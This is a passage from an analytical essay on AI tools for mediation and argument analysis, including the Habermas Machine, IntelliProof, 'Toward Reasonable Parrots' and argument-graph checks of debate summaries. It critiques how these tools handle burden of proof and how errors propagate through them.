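The AI mediator also asked for substantiation more often than people did. Hale and Gratch don't say whether these requests went to the person who had made a claim or to the one who doubted it, so we can't tell whether the mediator put the burden of proof on the right side.

The Habermas Machine avoids many of these difficulties because its question is fixed and its participants write to it in private. Its creators acknowledge that it can't check facts, keep people on topic or moderate a discussion. A follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), asks how to ensure that group statements derive faithfully from what participants wrote. It proposes building principles of fairness into the system and continuously monitoring whether the system follows them, but leaves live discussion to other systems or human moderators.

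### Tools that record claims or question them

A mediator could show its working by keeping a record of claims that everyone can see. *IntelliProof* (Eskandari Miandoab, Kowalyshyn and colleagues, 2025), a tool for analysing argumentative essays, displays such a record as an argument graph. Users enter claims, connect them and attach evidence from documents. GPT-4o then judges how well the evidence supports each claim and whether one claim supports or attacks another. It has to explain its classifications, and users can override them.

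The program combines these judgements into a credibility score for each claim:

*Sₜ* = tanh(Δ*E* + Σ*kⱼSₜ*₋₁).

Here *E* is the average score of the attached evidence, *kⱼ* is the score of each incoming link, *Sₜ*₋₁ is a credibility score from the previous step, and Δ is an adjustable weight. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. The formula averages the evidence but adds up the links, so a supporting claim entered twice in different words can count twice.

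The score also doesn't indicate who has to prove what. An essay has one author, so IntelliProof doesn't need to record who asserted a claim, who conceded it or what standard of proof applies. A mediator would have to add all of that. Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues report no evaluation of the model's classifications or of whether the tool helps people write better arguments.

*Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that questions its users instead of recording their claims. The name plays on "stochastic parrots", a phrase critics use for language models that produce text without understanding it. A reasonable parrot would give relevant arguments, support its claims with evidence and keep the discussion open. The sample version has four characters: a Socratic parrot that questions starting points, a Cynical one that rebuts, an Eclectic one that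 offers alternatives and an Aristotelian one that points out fallacies.

The second principle would make the system accept the ordinary burden of proof for whatever it asserts. But the four characters mostly ask questions, so the user does most of the justifying. Musi and colleagues intend this because they want people to practise critical thinking. But a mediator who questioned only one party this way would be taking sides.

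Their examples also show that a challenge can easily distort the argument it targets. A child who wants a new phone says that all their friends have one and that their own is "a bit old". With Llama 3.1, the Cynical parrot calls this the "everyone else has one" argument. It then asks whether the current phone lacks some feature, without acknowledging the child's point about its age. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one parrot addresses the phone's age, while another labels the reply an appeal to popularity. The proposal rests on a few sample conversations like these, with no test of whether users reason better afterwards.

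### When the record itself is wrong

Any mistake in extracting the claims carries over into the written record, which is how PERSUASIO's check for duplicates could hide a claim shift. Such mistakes are more dangerous when people use the record to check something else.

*Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* proposes building one argument graph from a debate and another from its summary, with the same policy proposals at the root of both. In a worked example, a proposal has one argument for it and three against. A summary that omits the three opposing arguments makes the proposal look well supported, and comparing the graphs reveals the omission.

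The comparison depends on the graphs being accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model chosen to draw them, classified 68% of the test pairs correctly, and the best model classified 74% correctly. If errors were independent, a model with 68% accuracy would get both links in a two-link chain right only 46% of the time. A mismatch between the graphs could therefore come from a bad summary or from a mistake in either graph.

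One remedy is to store each claim next to the speaker's exact words and ask the speaker to confirm the wording. Confirmation alone isn't enough, because the speaker may prefer an inaccurate version. Ana might approve "the buses are quicker" as a summary of turn 1 because by turn 7 she would rather defend that claim.
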